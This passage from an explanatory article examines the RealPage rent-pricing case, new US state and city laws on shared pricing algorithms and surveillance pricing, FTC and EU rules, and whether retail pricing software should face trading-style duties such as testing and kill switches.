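Many landlords used the software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that it set rents for about a third of all one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV, a local broadcaster. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, one of the landlords in the case, manages more than 820,000 homes.

Landlords' staff could check the software by refusing its recommendations, but the government alleged that RealPage had made it easier to accept them than to refuse them. Landlords could let the software accept recommendations automatically, while employees were expected to justify any override. For example, if an override takes five minutes and accepting every recommendation takes one click, a manager with 40 flats to let would need more than three hours to refuse them all.

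Making the software's recommendations easier to refuse would help only a little. The manager sees the recommended rent, last month's rent and perhaps some advertisements for nearby flats. If the software has already pushed up rents across the area, all of these are too high, and the manager has nothing to compare them with. Even a manager who has plenty of time and resists the automation bias described earlier couldn't find the error in a single recommendation.

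The property managers who review the software's recommended rents work for landlords, who gain from higher rents. Managers have good reason to refuse a rent that would leave a flat empty, but little reason to refuse one that tenants will reluctantly pay. Nobody checks how the recommendations affect rents across the market. Occasional refusals also hardly change the average rent. If recommendations are 5% above the competitive rent, and managers refuse one in ten and charge the competitive rent instead, rents are still 4.5% above the competitive level on average.

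The settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department mainly concerns RealPage's use of landlords' data. When the two sides announced it in November 2025, ProPublica reported that RealPage would stop offering software that used landlords' non-public, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents, and would stop running the market surveys that collected such data. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in 2026, while North Carolina's own case against the company was still going on.

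The landlord Greystar also reached a court-approved settlement with the Justice Department and agreed to pay nine states $7 million. In June 2026, a judge approved a separate $7 million settlement between nine states and another landlord, LivCor (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Some states have also passed laws on shared pricing software. RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department ended that case without a ruling on whether the software broke the law or how much it added to rents.

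Restricting the data is a better remedy than asking managers to refuse more often, because it changes every recommendation at once. It works when competitors share private information through one company, but it would not have stopped Calvano's programs, which learned to keep prices high using only their own profits and prices that any competitor could see. To catch those, somebody would have to test the software itself, for instance by feeding it a sudden price cut from a rival and recording how it responds. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities do this when they suspect collusion, and a company could run the same test before it lets a program set prices. But the test only detects whether a program punishes a rival's price cut, so it would miss trading programs that hold back because they learned badly, and it would not flag a fast repricer that undercuts a slower shop.

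## What do the rules on automated pricing require?

Most of the newer rules on automated pricing restrict the data that pricing software may use or require sellers to tell customers how they set a price. Few limit the price itself, and none closely matches trading firms' duties to test their programs and keep a kill switch. US states are making most of these rules. More than 50 bills on surveillance pricing were pending in 26 states when New Jersey passed its law in July 2026, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

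### Competitors' data

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or influence a price. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, as National Law Review, a legal news site, explains. It also bans doing either while coercing somebody to adopt the recommended price. The state attorney general and private plaintiffs can both sue under the Cartwright Act, and AB 325 makes it harder for defendants to get some conspiracy claims dismissed early.

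The definition doesn't seem to require private data, so an ordinary repricer that many sellers buy and that reads rivals' public prices could count as a common pricing algorithm. Using it is illegal only if there is also an agreement or coercion. Two shops that both charge $18 for a $15 water bottle would probably be within the law if each had chosen its software independently. The law is better suited to shared software like RealPage's than to programs that separately learn not to undercut each other.

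AB 325 doesn't define "coerces", so courts will have to. They may need to decide, for example, whether a supplier coerces landlords if its software lets staff accept a recommended rent in one click but requires them to justify every refusal.

Connecticut and New Jersey have passed stricter laws that apply only to rents. Since 1 January 2026, Connecticut has banned setting rents with software that uses competitors' non-public data to advise landlords on what to charge or whether to leave a flat empty. The state enforces this under its antitrust act. Landlords may still use reports that only publish existing rents in aggregate and don't recommend future ones.

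New Jersey's FAIR Act, also part of the state's antitrust law, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review, the act bans landlords from paying for software that collects sensitive information from two or more owners and uses it to recommend rents. Suppliers can't avoid the ban by mixing private data with public data, because the law treats the mixture as private. The ban also covers a supplier that sends several owners recommendations from the same algorithm in a way that helps them raise rents in parallel. It does not affect a landlord who types neighbours' advertised rents into a conventional spreadsheet to work out a rent.

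These rent laws may not survive in court. A federal court in New York has blocked the state's ban on algorithmic rent-setting and treated pricing recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects to some extent. *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), an article by the New York law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, warns that the same reasoning could threaten parts of the city's new law on personal data.

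### Personal data

| Place | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price | 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery companies may not use personal data to charge a customer more for most food | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery companies may not personalise prices, and other online sellers must disclose it | 1 July 2027 |
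| New Jersey | Sellers may not use personal data to vary the price of groceries and many household goods | 1 August 2027 |
| New York City | Businesses may not use personal data and an algorithm to charge customers different prices | One year after the mayor signs |

All the bans have exceptions, mostly for discounts and loyalty programmes.

New York State's law requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", and the state attorney general enforces it. Customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people. If it appeared beside every product in an online shop, customers would probably learn to ignore it, much as Citigroup's traders got used to a pop-up full of warnings. Connecticut will require a more informative notice, which states that the seller *increased* the price using the customer's data.

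On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice with a ban. The bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on 24 November. She had until the end of 2026 to act, according to International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026), a headline that is accurate only if she signs. The ban would take effect 180 days after the bill became law, so if she signed on 31 December, it would start at the end of June 2027.

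New York City's council passed a similar ban on surveillance pricing on 12 November 2026 by 44 votes to 5, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supported it and had 30 days to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law.

Maryland's law is the narrowest of the bans. It applies to food shops of at least 15,000 square feet (about 1,400 square metres) and to food delivery companies. It uses the term "dynamic pricing" for personalised prices, so changing prices every hour for everyone doesn't count. An earlier version of the bill would have covered prices set for a group of consumers, but the final version covers only prices set for a single consumer. If software put 500 customers who rarely compare prices into one group and charged them all more, the shop could argue that it hadn't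 set a price for any one of them.

### Who can enforce the bans

In Maryland, only the attorney general's consumer protection division can enforce the restrictions. It must first notify the company and give it 45 days to correct the violation, and a company that corrects it in time faces no action for it. This is reasonable for an honest mistake, but a company may also be able to personalise prices until it receives a notice, then stop without paying a penalty.

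New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing. They can recover what they lost, or three times as much if the seller acted wilfully. Suppose a shop uses personal data to charge some customers $4.79 instead of $3.99 for eggs. Each of them loses 80 cents, so even triple damages would be only $2.40, too little for one customer to sue over. But the law also allows class actions, so 100,000 customers who paid the higher price could sue together for $240,000 in triple damages.

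The attorney general can also sue for $50,000 per violation or consumers' actual losses, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq. *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*, by the public broadcaster WHYY, instead reports fines of $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones, under the state's general consumer fraud law. According to WHYY, the Act covers goods and services in general, but according to Mondaq it covers only groceries and other everyday products. Mondaq is more likely to be right about the scope, since it lists the types of product covered.

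New York City's fines are smaller, at up to $1,000 per violation, but each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation. A shop that personalised prices for 5,000 customers could owe $5 million. Only the city may enforce the ban. The state bill would put the attorney general in charge of enforcement, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, plus refunds. Legislators removed consumers' right to sue from the state bill, and Consumer Reports has asked Hochul to restore it.

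A customer who sees only one price is unlikely to know about a violation, regardless of who has the right to sue. New York City's law helps by letting customers ask which personal data a business considered in setting a price and how it used them. The city can also demand the business's procedures and the underlying data. These disclosure duties cover lawful personalised discounts too, so businesses will need to record how they calculate them.

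### Would the bans have stopped Instacart?

Politicians often cite the Instacart tests when arguing for these laws. When New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed the state's ban, she repeated the estimate that a family could pay $1,200 more a year. But the bans apply to prices based on personal data, so they might not cover the tests if Instacart assigned the prices at random, as it said.

A lawyer could reply that an app has to recognise a customer's account to keep showing the same test price, and that an account number is personal data. A court might accept this, because New Jersey's definition covers any information linked to an identifiable consumer. A legislature that wanted to end random tests could avoid the argument by requiring sellers to charge everyone the same price for the same item at the same place and time, with exceptions for discounts.

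### The argument over discounts

Shops object that bans on personalised prices will end discounts. Mike Durant, who represents New York's grocers, said his members would stop offering loyalty programmes if the state bill became law as written, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). The attorney general's office disagrees, and told legislators that the bill would allow "just for you" coupons for things a family often buys, but not an extra discount to persuade a customer to buy an item already in their cart.

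Suppose a shop buys jars of coffee for $2 each. A hundred of its customers would pay up to $5 a jar, and another hundred up to $4. With good enough personal data, the shop could charge each group its maximum. If it must charge everyone the same price, it makes a profit of $400 at $4 but only $300 at $5, so it picks $4 and each customer in the first group saves a dollar. But if the second group has only 40 people, the shop makes $280 at $4 and $300 at $5, so it picks $5 and those 40 customers go without coffee. A ban on personalized prices can help some shoppers and hurt others, and the balance depends on the shop's mix of customers.

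The laws are meant to avoid this by allowing discounts, but a discount for one customer can amount to a surcharge for another. The shop could set a regular price of $5 and send the second group a coupon for $1 off, with the same result as the personalised prices. New Jersey therefore requires a shop to publish who qualifies for a discount and to treat all members of a loyalty programme alike. New York City allows discounts based on a customer's past purchases from the business, but the business may not combine that history with other personal data, such as which websites the customer has visited.

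### New Jersey's pause on electronic labels

New Jersey's law also bans shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for one year from 1 February 2027, though they may repair or replace labels they already use. The ban starts six months before the rest of the law takes effect. During that year, a state agency will study the labels and their connection with surveillance pricing. New York's Assembly declined to vote on a bill that would have banned such labels in grocery stores and pharmacies.

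The one large study of the labels found virtually no surge pricing, but it covered a single grocery chain, so it makes sense to collect more evidence. The New Jersey agency could compare stores that already have the labels with stores that don't. A year-long pause costs shops less than a permanent ban, though it also delays any savings from no longer changing paper labels by hand.

### The Federal Trade Commission

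The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, has investigated personalised pricing but has not made a rule on it. In July 2024 it voted 5–0 to order eight companies to provide information (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment*, 2026). The first findings, in January 2025, indicated that some retailers set individual prices using data as detailed as a visitor's mouse movements (Mondaq, *FTC Proposes Personalized Pricing Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

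In April 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a possible rule for food delivery platforms. Its notice, *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services* (2026), deals mainly with fees that customers discover only at checkout. It also cites evidence that platforms sometimes charge people different prices for the same goods, which makes platforms harder to compare. The notice describes a settlement in which Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds over its "free delivery" advertisements and subscription terms, not its price tests.

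On 19 August 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on personalised pricing. The public had until 25 September to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The statement would explain when the FTC considers personalised pricing unfair or deceptive under existing law, but would not create a new law. The FTC acknowledges that it has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, according to National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*.

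Under the draft, a seller would have to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data used. For instance, it would have to explain that it had used the customer's earlier purchases to estimate how much they were willing to pay, and couldn't simply call the price "specially selected". This would tell customers far more than New York's notice does. They still wouldn't know what other people were paying, but they would have a good reason to look at another shop.

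### Emergencies, European disclosure and concert tickets

Price-gouging laws limit price increases in emergencies. California's generally bans sellers of many essential goods and services from raising prices by more than 10% after officials declare an emergency, unless the sellers' own costs have risen. The law covers prices set by software as well as by people, so a shop that uses pricing software needs a way to apply the limit as soon as officials declare an emergency. The software can raise prices before then, so the shop also needs its own price ceiling.

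Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. National consumer authorities enforce this duty. It doesn't apply to prices that rise and fall with demand for everyone, and the directive doesn't require sellers to explain how they calculated a personalised price.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated Ticketmaster after fans complained about "dynamic pricing" in the 2024 sale of tickets for Oasis concerts. It found that Ticketmaster had sold standing tickets at two fixed prices and released the more expensive ones after the cheaper ones sold out, without making this clear to people waiting in the online queue. It found no evidence that software had adjusted prices in real time. To people in the queue, the tiered prices looked just like surge pricing, but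 a law that covered only algorithms would not have applied to them. In September 2025 Ticketmaster agreed to give fans 24 hours' notice of such tiered prices and more information about prices while they queue.

### How the duties compare with those in trading

| Duty of EU trading firms | Closest rule for retail prices |
|---|---|
| Test a program before using it | Nothing similar in the US state laws |
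| Block orders that break preset limits | Caps on price increases in emergencies |
| Keep a kill switch | Nothing similar in the US state laws |
| Have live alerts within five seconds | Nothing similar in the US state laws |
| Keep records of orders and programs | New York City's duty to explain personalised prices and give the city the data |

New Jersey also limits how often some prices may change. A shop may charge customers different prices if some of them cost more to supply, for example because they live further away, but it may not change such a price more than once in 24 hours. Unlike a trading firm's message limit, this limit applies only to these cost-based prices, so a shop that charges everyone the same can change its prices as often as it likes.

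Retail customers get some protection that share traders don't need, because everyone trading on an exchange's order book sees the same offers, so a seller there can't secretly charge one buyer more than another.

The laws on data would not have prevented the $23.7 million textbook or the penny prices, since neither involved personal data or an agreement between sellers. Amazon's requirement that sellers set a minimum and maximum price is the closest equivalent in those cases to a trading firm's limits. Amazon is a private company and can change this rule.

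### Should shops have the same duties?

The argument for legal limits is stronger for prices that are too high than for prices that are too low. A seller loses money when a fault prices its goods at a penny, so it already has a good reason to set a minimum price. But if a fault overcharges 50,000 customers by $2 each, the seller gains $100,000, and few customers notice or complain. The seller has less incentive to look for that fault, so a legal duty to check for it would do more good.

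There is also a good argument for making suppliers test their software. When the repricing tool failed in 2014, a fault in one company's software affected many small businesses that couldn't have inspected the code. A supplier can test its software once for all its customers, which saves each small seller from having to learn how. The test could also check whether the software punishes rivals' price cuts.

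The main argument against copying the trading rules is that shops can often undo a pricing mistake. The shop that overcharged 50,000 customers can refund the $100,000 if the customers paid online or by card. A trading firm usually can't reverse its trades, so Knight Capital had to bear its loss. But a shop can only give refunds if somebody notices the fault and the shop has kept records of who paid what. A duty to keep those records would therefore be easier to justify than most of the other duties. Refunds are also less useful to someone who needed a taxi in an emergency and couldn't afford the fare, or to a seller whose goods have already left the warehouse.

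Shops are also less closely linked than financial markets. If a supermarket charges $9 for eggs by mistake, customers can go elsewhere, and other supermarkets won't necessarily raise their prices. In trading, arbitrage programs can spread a price fall from one market to another within seconds. Sellers that use repricers are more closely linked than other shops, because one seller's mistake can set another's price, but even the textbook's price took about three days to double. A five-second alert would add little there, since a daily check would have been enough if somebody had acted on it.

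A kill switch would also have to work differently in a shop, because wrong prices stay on a website after the pricing software stops. The switch would have to restore the last prices the shop knows were right, or take the products off sale until someone has checked the prices.

Limits on price changes can also do harm by blocking reductions. Suppose the law allowed a shop to change each price by at most 10% a day. A grocer with $4 punnets of strawberries that will spoil tomorrow could cut the price only to $3.60, and would need seven days to get it below $2.

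A law could restrict only price increases, but that might make shops more reluctant to cut prices. A shop that reduced a $15 water bottle to $10 for a one-day sale would need five days to get back to $15, so it might not hold the sale. Measuring increases from the regular price instead of the previous day's price would solve this, since the shop could return to $15 the next morning. The law would then have to define the regular price, and shops would have an incentive to set it high.
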